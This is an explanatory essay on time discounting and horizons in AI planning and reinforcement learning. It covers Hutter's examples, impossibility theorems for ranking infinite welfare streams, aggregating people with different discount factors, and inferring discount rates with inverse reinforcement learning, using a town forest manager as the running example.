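A designer who doesn't want to choose any number can have the agent maximise its average reward per step over an endless future. The average is then unaffected by anything that happens only a finite number of times. A manager could neglect the forest for a thousand years and still achieve the highest possible average if it managed the forest perfectly ever after. A single sale of timber doesn't change the average either, so €1 million now, €2 million in thirty years and no sale at all score the same.

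Sometimes the average reward doesn't settle on a value. In Hutter's example, the reward is 1 for one step, 0 for two steps, 1 for four, 0 for eight and so on, so the running average keeps swinging between about one-third and two-thirds.

Hutter also proved a result that seems to make the choice of discount less important, but only in the limit. It applies to any discount weights that never rise and have a finite sum. An agent's discounted future value is scaled so that the weights add up to 1. If this value converges as the agent gets older, and the long-run average also converges, the two limits are equal. Two managers could therefore have the same limit even if one cleared the forest in the first year and the other kept it for centuries.

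An agent that maximizes the sum of undiscounted rewards over an endless future can also earn nothing, because it keeps putting off its reward. In another of Hutter's examples, an agent that works for s days in a row can then take s² days of holiday, and only holidays earn reward. An agent that lives for 110 days should work for 10 and rest for 100, and one that lives for 10,100 days should work for 100 and rest for 10,000. An agent that lives forever can always earn a longer holiday by working one more day, so it never stops working and its total reward is zero. If it had repeatedly worked for two days and rested for four, it would have spent two-thirds of its time on holiday.

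### Putting time into the rewards instead

Developers can safely drop the discount if the environment already makes later rewards smaller or less likely. Lattimore and Hutter trace this approach to work by Shane Legg and Hutter. If the manager's simulator includes the 3% yearly fire risk from the earlier example, a manager with no discount will still value a sale in year thirty at about 40% of its price. A developer can also write the timing into the reward itself, for instance by giving less reward for timber sold later.

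A reward rule that depends on time can express preferences that no discount function can. A discount function gives the same weight to everything that arrives in year thirty. A reward rule could discount timber by 3% a year and not discount clean drinking water at all. It could also reward building a footpath only if it opens while the residents who asked for it are alive.

In return, the developer has to make sure that the expected future reward shrinks towards zero over time, whatever the agent does. A forest that regrows and pays the same income forever breaks this condition. The developer also no longer has a single setting that makes the agent more or less short-sighted, so anyone who wants to know the manager's horizon would have to work it out from all the reward rules and the simulator together.

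### Why no horizon is long enough for every task

Hutter argues that every way of discounting later rewards introduces a time scale. In exponential discounting, whoever chooses γ also chooses the effective horizon, even though there is no explicit deadline. Letting γ approach 1 brings back the problems of an endless undiscounted future.

For any γ below 1, some tasks need a longer horizon. For example, an agent might choose between earning 0.1 points per step forever and preparing for N steps, which earns nothing, then earning 1 point per step forever. It will prepare only if γ^N is above 0.1. At γ = 0.99 the agent refuses any preparation of 230 steps or more, even though it would earn ten times as much per step afterward. At γ = 0.999 the limit is about 2,300 steps. The same problem can arise in exploration, such as when an agent chooses repeatedly between slot machines with unknown payouts.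 Hutter cites results showing that for any γ below 1, even the best possible strategy can settle on the worse machine for good, because discounting makes the later gains from further tests too small to justify them.

Raising γ as the agent gets older won't solve this, because it changes the relative weights of future dates and makes the agent abandon its plans. Hutter's most ambitious proposal is to weight step k by 2^−K(k), where K(k) is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs k. The resulting horizon grows faster than any computable function. But no program can calculate K(k) for every k, so a real agent could only approximate these weights.

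In 2003 Hutter was unsure whether the choice of horizon would be a minor detail or a central topic for any AI system that plans. The theory still takes the horizon as given. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) prove that an agent can come arbitrarily close to optimal performance in a very wide range of environments, if its learning method can represent the consequences of its own behaviour. Optimal performance here is the highest discounted return for a γ supplied in advance. An agent that refuses 230 steps of preparation can be optimal in this sense, and falls short only by the standard of someone who cares about what comes afterwards.

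### Counting every generation equally, forever

The town might refuse to pick a time scale and ask the manager to count all generations equally, without end. Simple addition breaks down over an endless future, but a ranking of futures doesn't have to come from addition. Economists describe a future as an infinite *stream* of numbers, one for each generation's welfare, and look for a ranking of streams with these properties:

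- It is *complete* and *transitive*: it compares every pair of streams, and if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- It is *anonymous*: swapping the welfare of two generations makes a stream neither better nor worse.
- It respects *Pareto*: a stream is better if some generation is better off and none is worse off. *Weak Pareto* requires this verdict only when every generation is better off.

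Adding up the welfare of a fixed number of generations gives a ranking with all these properties, but a series of results limits which rankings can have them when there are infinitely many generations.

In *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, Diamond (1965) studied whether rankings of this kind can be continuous, meaning that they do not jump when streams change by ever smaller amounts. Consider streams in which one generation has welfare 1 and all the others have 0. By anonymity these streams are all equally good, and by Pareto each is better than a stream of zeros. As the generation with welfare 1 is placed further in the future, any particular generation eventually has 0, so the streams approach the stream of zeros without becoming any worse. The ranking therefore has to jump at the limit. A discounted sum avoids the jump because the weight on the generation with welfare 1 shrinks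 towards zero.

A defender of equal treatment could object that this notion of "approaching" already neglects the distant future. Under a stricter notion, two streams are close only if every generation fares almost equally well in both. According to *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* (Zame, 2007), Diamond's result also rules out continuity in this stricter sense. The result doesn't rule out discontinuous rankings.

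Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra showed in 2003 that, continuous or not, no ranking with these properties can come from a numerical score. Two levels of welfare, 0 and 1, are enough for the argument:

1. List all the fractions between 0 and 1 in some order, and match each with one generation. For any real number r between 0 and 1, let x(r) be the stream in which a generation has 1 if its fraction is below r and 0 otherwise.
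2. Let y(r) be the same stream with one of the zeros raised to 1. By Pareto it must score higher than x(r), so there is a gap between the two scores.
3. Take a larger number s. The stream x(s) has infinitely many more 1s than x(r), while y(r) has only one more. After swapping at most two generations in y(r), x(s) is better for some generations and worse for none. So x(s) scores higher than y(r), and the gap for s lies entirely above the gap for r.
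4. Every real number between 0 and 1 therefore has a gap of its own, and no two gaps overlap. Each gap contains a fraction. But there are more real numbers than fractions, so the score can't exist.

This matters for AI systems because reinforcement learning compares plans by a single number, their total reward. No such total, discounted or not, can rank all infinite reward streams while both treating all times equally and always preferring a stream that is better at some time and worse at none (the Pareto principle).

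A ranking can exist without a score, and in 1980 Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved that such a ranking does exist. But his proof relies on the axiom of choice, which guarantees that certain mathematical objects exist without showing how to construct them. Zame showed that this reliance is unavoidable. If welfare can take any value from 0 to 1, the axioms behind most of economics and classical analysis are not enough to prove or disprove that a complete, transitive and anonymous ranking with weak Pareto exists. Even with the axiom of choice, nobody can explicitly define a ranking and prove that it has these properties. Luc Lauwers independently reached a similar result by a different route. A developer therefore couldn't write such a ranking into a program and prove that it was correct.

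Zame also claimed that any anonymous ranking must leave almost all pairs of streams tied or uncompared. In a correction, also titled *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, Greinecker and Nielsen disprove this by showing that some anonymous rankings put one stream strictly above the other in almost every pair. Their proof also relies on the axiom of choice, so Zame's main conclusions stand.

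### Ways round the impossibility

One way out is to give up completeness. Under the *overtaking criterion*, one stream is better than another if its running total eventually stays ahead by at least some fixed amount. Suppose careful forestry gives every generation a welfare of 2, while heavy felling gives the first five generations 10 each and all later ones 1. Careful forestry's total is 40 lower after five generations, catches up at the forty-fifth and is higher from then on, so careful forestry is better under this criterion.

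But the criterion can't rank the stream 1, 0, 1, 0, … against 0, 1, 0, 1, …, because the first stream's lead keeps returning to zero. It can't be turned into a score either, which *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams* (Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero, 2007) proves for Carl Christian von Weizsäcker's version. An agent has to act even when the criterion doesn't rank its options, so the developers would need a further rule for those cases.

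Zame lists two other incomplete criteria. Comparing long-run averages ignores the first five generations in the forestry example, however badly they fare. Under the *patient limit*, a stream is better if its discounted sum is higher for every γ close enough to 1. This ranks 1, 0, 1, 0, … above 0, 1, 0, 1, …, but it also ranks a benefit for one generation above the same benefit for the next, so it isn't fully impartial.

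Others keep a numerical score and weaken Pareto. *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders* (2020) describes a formula by Petri that works if welfare has only finitely many levels. The formula guarantees a higher score only when the generations that gain make up a lasting share of the future. Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, require a higher score whenever no generation loses and all but finitely many gain. They prove that such an anonymous score exists exactly when the possible levels of welfare contain no subset ordered like the integers, negative and positive. This allows levels of 1, 2, 3 and so on, but not a continuous range from 0 to 1.

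The score they construct for levels 1, 2, 3, … shows the drawbacks this approach can have. It has no discount rate, but few people would call it neutral. It first counts the generations at the lowest level and ranks futures with fewer of them higher. One generation at level 1 followed by an endless run at level 1,000 therefore ranks below a future in which everyone is at level 2. If infinitely many generations are at level 1, the other generations don't affect the score, so a future that alternates between 1 and 1,000 scores the same as one that stays at 1 forever.

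The town could also deny that the future is endless. It could then value all generations equally and give later ones less weight only because humanity might die out before they are born, as the Stern Review did. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2018) develop an objective that treats people equally when the size of the population is uncertain. They also report that Kenneth Arrow accepted, perhaps reluctantly, the force of Tjalling Koopmans's argument that no satisfactory ranking of infinite streams treats everyone equally. That argument is about the limits of ranking infinite streams, and it gives no reason to think that people born later matter less.

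### What the mathematics leaves to the town

The town can write down a horizon exactly, for example as "γ = 0.99 per year" or "everything until 2076 counts in full." The theorems also narrow the choice. If the town wants weights that depend only on delay and a manager that keeps to its plans, it must discount exponentially or not at all. If it wants a score for every possible endless future, it must give up either some impartiality or some concern for gains that reach only a few generations.

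But no theorem supplies the number, and the conditions themselves are open to dispute. A manager that keeps its initial weights for a century holds later residents to the priorities of the people who set them. A sliding ten-year window leaves out everyone born after the window closes. An average over all time gives no weight to any particular generation, including the one that commissioned the system. Even a discount based only on the risk of extinction assumes that all generations matter equally. Each formula specifies exactly how much future people count, and the town has to decide whether to accept that weighting.

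## Combining people whose horizons differ

Each of those formulas gives the forest manager one set of weights for the future, but the town's residents may not agree on one. Suppose half of them discount the future at 1% a year and the other half at 7%. The manager could try to serve them all by adding up how good each plan is for each resident. But if it repeats this calculation every year, it may never carry out the plan it chose, even though each resident is time consistent.

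### One day of play, then work

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, shows the problem with an agent that has two objectives, work and play. Each day it does one or the other. A day of work earns 0.3 points, discounted at γ = 0.9, and a day of play earns 0.5 points, discounted at γ = 0.5. The agent scores a plan by adding the two discounted totals:

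| Plan | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Play every day | 0.5/(1 − 0.5) | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 0.3/(1 − 0.9) | 3.00 |
| Play for one day, then work | 0.5 + 0.9 × 3.00 | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work | 0.75 + 0.81 × 3.00 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play for one day and then work forever, so the agent plays today and intends to start work tomorrow. If it recalculates tomorrow, it gets the same table and plays again. It ends up playing every day, which is the worst of the four plans. Neither objective causes this by itself, since each has a constant discount factor.

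### Why the discount factors would have to match

Adding up scores is only one way to combine objectives. Pitis asks whether any method could meet these conditions:

- *Expected utility*: the agent gives each plan a numerical value and ranks uncertain prospects by their average value, weighted by probability.
- *Dynamic consistency*: another name for time consistency.
- *Pareto indifference*: if every party is indifferent between two plans, so is the agent.
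- *Technical conditions*: the method works whatever the parties' preferences are, and every party's preferences can affect the result.

Pitis proves that no method meets them all if the parties can have different discount factors and the agent's preferences depend only on its present situation.

The proof starts from a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Expected utility and Pareto indifference together imply that the agent's value for a plan is a weighted sum of the parties' values, with fixed weights w₁ and w₂ (plus a constant, which doesn't matter here). Now suppose the forest manager has settled what to do this year and is comparing two plans for next year onwards. Let D₁ be how much better the first plan is for party 1, as judged next year, and D₂ the same for party 2. The manager can calculate its preference today in two ways:

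1. It can discount each party's difference by that party's own factor and then combine them, which gives w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂.
2. It can combine the differences and then discount the result by its own factor γ, which gives γ(w₁D₁ + w₂D₂).

The conditions require both answers to be the same. If party 1 is indifferent between two plans and party 2 is not, then D₁ is zero and the two expressions are equal only if γ₂ = γ. The same argument with the parties swapped gives γ₁ = γ, so both parties must have the same discount factor as the manager. The technical conditions guarantee that such plans can exist and that neither weight is zero.

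Weakening Pareto indifference would be hard to justify, because it is already a mild condition that doesn't require the agent to prefer a plan everyone prefers. The town could instead overrule its residents and apply one correct discount factor to all of them, but Pitis leaves open whether a correct one exists.

### Letting the weights shrink

Pitis's own solution is to let the agent's preferences depend on the past. After each step, the agent multiplies each party's weight by that party's discount factor. In the example, the weights on work and play both start at 1 and fall to 0.9 and 0.5 after a day. On the second day, working from then on scores 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70. Playing for one more day and then working scores 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.70 = 2.68, so the agent starts work as planned.

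This agent needs some memory, because it faces the same options every day but should play only on the first day. One extra number for each party is enough, so the agent doesn't need a full record of the past.

Under this scheme, impatient parties lose influence. If the town's two groups start with equal weights, the 1% group has about six times the weight of the 7% group after thirty years, and about 400 times after a century. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two hotel owners, Alice (γ = 2/3) and Bob (γ = 1/3). Each earns $3 million a year. If they expanded the hotel, each would lose $1 million that year and earn $6 million in every later year. Alice would expand at once and Bob never would. Their combined discounted earnings are $13 million if they expand at once, $13.5 million if they never expand, and $14.1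 million if they wait two years, which is the best option.

Bahmani and colleagues prove that the plan with the highest total always ends up following the most patient party and uses the others' preferences only to break ties. An agent can carry out such a plan with a simple step counter, and a computer can find it efficiently unless some discount factors are nearly equal. Finding the best plan for an agent with no memory is NP-hard, which means no known efficient method always works. Forbidding memory makes the agent harder to design and can worsen its results.

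The other drawback is that the first residents' wishes bind every later generation, because the weights chosen at the start determine all the later ones. Pitis calls this a first-period dictatorship. Giving every future generation some weight from the start doesn't solve the problem, because if there is no last generation and welfare has an upper limit, a finite number of early generations still decides the outcome.

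### Historical discounting

Pitis proposes a compromise called *historical discounting*, in which the influence of past wishes fades. At each step, the agent updates party i's weight as follows:

$$\text{new weight} = \eta \left( \text{old weight} \times \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma} \right) + (1-\eta) \times \text{weight the present generation would choose}$$

Here γ is the agent's own discount factor, which the theory does not specify, and η (eta) is a number between 0 and 1. The original plan binds forever if η is 1, and each generation decides for itself if η is 0.

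Pitis tries this in a version of the work and play example where tastes change. Over the first ten days, the desire to play immediately gives way to a desire for an occasional day of play. The results include:

| η | What the agent does | Value judged on the first day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | plays for 5 days, then every tenth day | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | plays for 3 days, then every tenth day | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | plays for 1 day, works for 14, then plays every tenth day | 3.105 |
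| 0.98 | plays for 1 day, works for 50, then plays every tenth day | 3.198 |
| 1 | plays for 1 day, then works forever | 3.200 |

At η = 0.9, by first-day standards, the plan is worth only 3% less than the best possible one, and the new tastes prevail after about two weeks. The loss is small because someone with these discount factors cares little about days so far ahead. A more patient first generation would lose more by being overruled. The table also leaves out the loss, by later days' standards, from the delay before the new tastes prevail. The designer also has to choose η, which amounts to choosing how long past wishes should count.

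Historical discounting is not fully dynamically consistent, because the agent gradually abandons its first plan. Pitis also considers resetting the weights every N steps, but in the original example the agent would then take a day off after every reset.

### Inconsistent or dictatorial

Jackson and Yariv (2011) prove a similar result in *Collective Dynamic Choice* for groups whose members share the same stream of benefits. If the members' discount factors differ, any collective utility function that respects unanimous preferences must be either time-inconsistent or dictatorial, meaning that it follows one person's preferences.

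In their example, Constantine has a daily discount factor of 0.5 and Patience has one of 0.8. They can have 10 units of benefit each today or 15 each tomorrow. Their discounted benefits add up to 20 for today and 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5 for tomorrow, so they take the 10 now. If both options come a day later, the totals are 13 and 13.35, so they prefer to wait. As a pair, they show the preference reversal seen in individuals, although each of them is consistent. If a population's discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, adding up its preferences gives a benefit t days away a weight of exactly 1/(1 + t), which is the hyperbolic curve with k = 1.

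Jackson and Yariv show that a compromise discount factor, somewhere between the members' own, can lead a group to choose an option that every member likes less. For example, one person might care only about the first period, with a discount factor of 0, while another counts all periods equally, with a discount factor of 1. Both prefer benefits of 11, 4 and 16 over three periods to a steady 10, 10 and 10, because the first person gets 11 instead of 10 and the second gets a total of 31 instead of 30. But a planner with a discount factor of 0.5 values the steady stream at 17.5 and the uneven one at 17, and so chooses the steady one.

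Voting on plans doesn't solve the problem either. If we add a third voter with a discount factor of 0.5 and a third option of 12, 4 and 13, one majority prefers the uneven stream to the steady one, another prefers the new option to the uneven stream, and a third majority prefers the steady stream to the new option. The winner may therefore depend on the order of the votes.

Millner and Heal (2016) reply in *Collective Intertemporal Choice* that Jackson and Yariv define time consistency too strictly. Jackson and Yariv require a group to make the same choice when both options move a day later. Keeping to a plan requires this only if the group also judges the future in the same way at every date, a property called *time invariance*. Millner and Heal would often give up time invariance and let each person's weight shrink by that person's discount factor, as in Pitis's solution. If Constantine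 and Patience planned today to wait for a larger benefit on day two, they would then still wait when day one came.

This also affects how to read an experiment by Jackson and Yariv, in which people made choices for others who had been assigned different discount factors. About three-quarters of the participants showed a bias towards the present, and fewer than 2% were consistent by Jackson and Yariv's definition. Millner and Heal object that the participants made one-off choices and could never revise a plan, so the experiment couldn't show whether they would stick to one.

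Whether shrinking weights are fair depends on who is affected. Millner and Heal imagine twins, Ada and Bertha, who share an inheritance equally at sixty. Ten years later, impatient Ada has spent most of her half and Bertha has saved. A planner with time-invariant preferences would divide what is left equally again, taking money from Bertha to give to Ada. Most people would find that unfair, because Ada has already had her share.

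Their other example is a country with enough oil to last for generations. Those who favoured fast extraction at the start may be dead by the time their group loses influence, and the people born since then never agreed to the plan. Millner and Heal predict that each generation will decide afresh in such cases, but they don't present this as an ethical ideal. The town's forest raises both issues, because many of today's residents will still be alive in thirty years but hardly any will be in a hundred.

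### A combined rate that falls over time

Another approach is to let the group's discount rate vary with how far ahead a benefit lies. In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, Weitzman (1998) considered uncertainty about future interest rates. He argued that someone who thinks 1% and 7% equally likely should average the weights these rates give, rather than the rates themselves. For a benefit a century away, the weights are about 0.37 and 0.001, and their average of 0.18 corresponds to a single rate of 1.7%. Discounting at the average rate of 4% would give a weight of 0.018, about ten times smaller. The further ahead the benefit lies, the closer the combined rate gets to the lowest one, because the higher rate adds almost nothing to the average weight.

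*Gamma Discounting* (Weitzman, 2001) applied the same averaging to the discount rates recommended by 2,160 economists. *Positively Gamma Discounting* (Freeman and Groom, 2014) reports that these rates ran from −3% to 27%, and calculates that the combined rate falls from 4% for next year to 2.4% over a century and 1.3% over four centuries.

Freeman and Groom argue that this steep fall depends on what the economists meant. If they were giving ethical views, surveying more economists doesn't reduce the disagreement, and averaging the weights is defensible, though so is taking the median rate. If they were forecasting interest rates, their errors partly cancel, so the combined forecast is much less uncertain than any single one and the combined rate falls far less. Even if the survey contained only as much information as twelve independent forecasts, the rate over four centuries would be 72%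 of the short-term rate, compared with 32% under Weitzman's method. Gollier (2016), in *Gamma discounters are short-termist*, also objects that no social preference within the standard economic framework supports Weitzman's rule in general.

Averaging also gives patient people a great deal of influence. *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon* (Dong, Tol and Wang, 2025) used survey data from 79,273 people in 76 countries to estimate the harm from emitting another tonne of carbon, valued according to each person's preferences. The average estimate was about $31, but the median was $7, and a calculation using average preferences gave about $5. The ratio between the average estimate and the figure for average preferences is uncertain, because the researchers had to convert survey scores into discount rates. It was 5.6 in the main estimate and between 4 and 14 with other conversion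 methods.

A falling rate doesn't settle whether the town should keep to its plans. Suppose it has a young stand of trees that will be worth €1 million in thirty years or €2 million in sixty. If the town averages the weights of the 1% and 7% groups, it values these sales today at about €0.43 million and €0.56 million, so it plans to wait for the later one. If it applies the same averages again in year thirty, the immediate sale is worth €1 million and the later one only €0.86 million, so it fells the trees. If it instead keeps the original weights for each date, it waits, but in year thirty the 1% group has six times the influence of the 7% group.

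## Inferring a person's horizon from their choices

The town can't weigh a 1% group against a 7% group unless someone knows those rates. A developer might try to estimate them from what residents do, such as how much they save or whether they choose a smaller sum now over a larger one later. The usual method is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which looks for a reward that would explain the observed behaviour. It is called inverse because ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for good behaviour.

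For this, the developer needs a *behavioural model*, a rule for how someone with a given reward would act. A common one assumes that people tend to choose the best option but sometimes make mistakes:

$$P(a) \propto e^{\alpha Q(a)}$$

Here Q(a) is the total discounted reward the person expects after action a, and α sets how reliably they pick the best action. At α = 1, a person choosing between two options picks the better one about 73% of the time if its Q is 1 point higher. The algorithm favours the candidate rewards that make the observed choices most probable. Only differences in Q matter, because adding 5 points to every option doesn't change the probabilities.

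### Three reasons to take $100

Suppose someone takes $100 now over $110 in a month. Any of these explanations would fit:

| Explanation | Value of $100 now | Value of $110 in a month |
|---|---|---|
| They are impatient, with a monthly γ of 0.88 | 100 | 110 × 0.88 = 96.80 |
| They see only an 88% chance that the payment will come | 100 | 110 × 0.88 = 96.80 |
| They have a bill due, and paying it today saves a $13.20 late fee | 113.20 | 110 |

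The $100 is worth $3.20 more in every row, so the model predicts the same behaviour from all three people, including how often they make mistakes.

An AI pension adviser that mistook distrust for impatience could harm the person it advises. A γ of 0.88 a month is about 0.22 a year, so money thirty years away would count for almost nothing and the adviser would recommend saving nothing. But the person may care a great deal about retirement and only doubt that the stranger will pay the $110. Other choices could help distinguish these explanations. The distrustful person would wait if a bank guaranteed the payment, and the person with the bill would wait once they had paid it.

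Vague forecasts can look like impatience too. Suppose a perfectly patient person estimates later outcomes with an error whose variance grows in proportion to the delay, and sensibly moves each uncertain estimate towards a prior guess of zero. On average, they will act as if they weighted an outcome t steps away by the hyperbolic curve 1/(1+kt), where k is a constant.

### Why researchers fix the discount factor first

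Suppose someone goes running on exactly half of all days, and their later choices show that being fit at the next step is worth 10 points to them. Running and staying at home must then be equally good for them, so the effort of running must subtract 10γ points, where γ is their discount factor. That is 9 points if γ is 0.9 and 5 points if γ is 0.5. Every value of γ fits their choices perfectly if the effort is given the matching number of points.

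Economists have proved that, without further assumptions, any discount factor from 0 up to (but not including) 1 can explain a person's choices exactly, given suitable payoffs. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) traces this result to work by John Rust in 1994 and by Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar in 2002. Researchers therefore usually fix the discount factor at a plausible value, such as 0.95, and estimate only the payoffs. Developers of inverse reinforcement learning have mostly done the same, according to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024).

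To learn the discount factor from choices, a researcher needs something that changes a future payoff but not the present one. If a health insurer promises the runner a later bonus worth 2 points, running becomes 2γ points more attractive. At α = 1, the person would run on about 86% of days if γ is 0.9, and on about 73% if γ is 0.5. Economists have used the resale price of textbooks and the expected quality of future video games in this way. But Abbring and Daljord show that in longer decisions, such evidence can be consistent with several discount factors. The method also assumes that the bonus doesn't change how running feels today. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) relies instead on assumptions about the shape of the payoffs.

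A bias towards the present makes the problem harder. A common model gives a future outcome t steps away the weight βδ^t, where β is an extra penalty on everything that isn't immediate. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, find that choices can reveal the product βδ precisely, but β and δ separately much less precisely. The separate values matter a great deal for long horizons. A person with β = 0.7 and δ = 0.95 gives the next step a weight of 0.665, and so does a person with β = 0.95 and δ = 0.7. Ten steps ahead, the first person's weight is 0.42 and the second's is 0.03.

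Abbring and colleagues suggest looking for preference reversals and for people who restrict their own later choices, for example by locking savings away. A patient person with vague forecasts would also show reversals, but would have no reason to lock anything away.

### Three ways to plan a gym visit

In Skalse and Abate's gym example, the plan to join and exercise looks worthwhile at the start, but exercising no longer does once the person has bought the membership. What they do depends on how they deal with this conflict, and Skalse and Abate define three behavioural models:

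| Model | How the person plans | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Resolute | keeps to the plan that was best at the start | joins and exercises |
| Naive | follows whatever plan looks best now, without expecting to change their mind | joins, then goes home |
| Sophisticated | foresees their later choices and does the best they can given them | never joins |

The sophisticated person doesn't join the gym because they know they would waste the membership fee. To an observer, they look just like someone who doesn't care about fitness.

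### What unlimited data leaves open

Now suppose the observer knows which of the three models the person follows, their exact discount function and how often they make mistakes, and can watch them for as long as necessary. Only the reward is unknown. Skalse and Abate prove that the observer still can't, in general, work out the best course of action under a different discount function.

Suppose the person can take a reward now or a different reward two steps later. Their hyperbolic weight on the later one is 1/3, while an AI adviser with γ = 0.9 would give it a weight of 0.81. The observer considers two explanations:

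| | Reward now | Reward later | Values to the person | Values to the adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation A | 4 | 3 | 4 and 1 | 4 and 2.43 |
| Explanation B | 10 | 21 | 10 and 7 | 10 and 17.01 |

Under both explanations, the person values taking the reward now 3 points more than waiting, so they would make the same choice. But the adviser should recommend taking the reward now under A and waiting under B. The proof likewise adds x to a reward available now and x/d(t) to a reward t steps later, which leaves the person's choices unchanged but can change which option is best under any other discount function.

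The damage from this ambiguity depends on how widely the two discount functions differ across delays. If they differ at any delay that can occur, the ambiguity leads to different behaviour in some environment. If they already differ at the first step, it does so in nearly every environment where actions affect what comes next. Two exponential curves with different values of γ are enough to cause this, so neither curve has to be hyperbolic. A system that only has to predict what the person will do in the same situation can safely use either explanation, but the ambiguity causes trouble for an adviser trying to help people achieve what they would want if they were more patient.

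This result covers resolute, naive and sophisticated people, in tasks that end within a fixed number of steps. For naive and sophisticated people, Skalse and Abate also show that two rewards produce the same behaviour if and only if, in each state, switching between them changes the value of every action by the same amount. They leave the exact condition for resolute people open, because a resolute person's choice can depend on how long ago they made the plan, while the rewards in the model can't.

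The theorem guarantees that a misleading reward exists, but that reward may be implausible. If the developer knew that the later reward couldn't be worth 21 points, they could rule out explanation B. That knowledge would have to come from somewhere other than the person's choices.

### Several people with the same goal

Watching several people can help if they want the same thing and differ only in patience. Yao and colleagues give the example of doctors who take patients off ventilators at different speeds. Their simplest test simulated three experts. The most impatient went straight for a reward of 10. The next went for a reward of 6 and then the 10, and the most patient tried for a reward of 7 and then the 10, although each attempt had a 40% chance of failing.

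A simple extension of a standard algorithm gave the experts discount factors of 0, 1 and 1. The researchers call this solution degenerate, because experts with the same reward and discount factor should have no reason to behave differently. They therefore required each expert's behaviour to be strictly better than the others' in at least one situation, by that expert's own standards. The estimates became 0, 0.35 and 1. The order is right, but 0.35 is too low, because the middle expert's behaviour is optimal only for a discount factor between about 0.43 and 0.87.

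A second algorithm, for experts who act partly at random, also got the order of their discount factors right but not the values. It estimated 0.53, 0.82 and 0.98, when the true values were 0.3, 0.5 and 0.95. For the most patient expert, that means an effective horizon of 50 steps instead of the true 20.

With only two experts, Yao and colleagues found a fitting reward for every pair of discount factors they tried. About 40% of these rewards lost more than half of the achievable value on new tasks. With three experts, only the true discount factors fitted, among those on a grid with steps of 0.01. But that test required an exact fit. In practice the algorithm accepts near matches, so more combinations remain possible.

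The town's residents may not share a goal. One may discount the future heavily and so want the trees felled, while another may want them felled because they block the view. Yao and colleagues leave for future work the case where both rewards and horizons differ.

### Tuning the horizon to predict choices

A developer can also treat the discount factor as a setting to tune. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, simulated experts with a discount factor of 0.99 in four grid-based tasks. They learned a reward from 80% of the experts' choices at each of twenty discount factors, and kept the one that best predicted the other 20%.

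The best discount factor was below 0.99 for every amount of data tested. For one of the two algorithms, it started high, fell sharply as the data increased, then gradually rose. A long horizon lets an algorithm explain choices with many more possible policies, so it can more easily fit chance patterns in a small sample.

Tuning the discount factor γ is a good way to imitate someone, but it doesn't measure their patience. The experts' γ was 0.99 throughout, and the tuned value changed only with the amount of data. A developer who mistook the tuned value for the person's own discount factor would conclude that the person cared less about the future than they did.

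### Modelling people who give in to temptation

Someone may smoke every day while wishing to quit. A standard algorithm for inferring preferences from choices would output that they value smoking more than quitting. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) instead includes such weaknesses in the behavioural model. Its program calculates how well each of many hypothetical people would explain the observed choices. These people differ in their preferences, beliefs, discount rates and error rates, and in whether they foresee their own future inconsistency (sophisticated) or not (naive).

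In one example, a person sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. A naive person might do this even if they preferred the café when they set out. A sophisticated person might take a longer route to avoid the shop. Evans and colleagues tested their program on three trips by someone who ended up with doughnuts twice and reached the café once, by the longer route. A model that doesn't account for time inconsistency infers that the person prefers doughnuts. Their program gave a 59% probability that the person prefers the café, and 54% of 50 human judges also thought so.

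The margin of error for the judges was 7 percentage points, so they may have been evenly split. Their agreement with the program shows only that its inference seems natural to people, because the walker was imaginary and had no real preference to check it against. In another experiment, where judges didn't know what the walker believed, many attributed the route to a mistake, such as the walker not knowing that a nearer doughnut shop was open.

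The program also treats the undiscounted value as the person's real preference, which favors their plans over their impulses. That seems right for a smoker who regrets every cigarette, but it may be wrong for someone who talks about quitting only to please their family.

A more detailed model won't remove every error. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) argues that no behavioural model will ever be fully accurate outside very narrow settings, because human behaviour is too complex. The paper also describes work by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann on learning the model and the reward together from the same choices. An algorithm that looks for the simplest overall explanation can then always settle on a useless one, such as "this person wants whatever they do", which is very simple and fits every cigarette the person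 smokes.

People's choices also change as they gain experience, so a new saver's early decisions may be weak evidence of their patience. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study people whose decisions improve over time. They prove that some methods for inferring such a person's reward have guarantees, and that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

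### Asking people instead

The developer could ask the person. Someone who took the $100 can explain that they didn't trust the offer, which an observer couldn't learn from watching that same choice, even repeatedly. An answer can also supply the outside knowledge that Skalse and Abate's observer lacks. If the person says the later reward matters less to them than the earlier one, explanation B is no longer credible.

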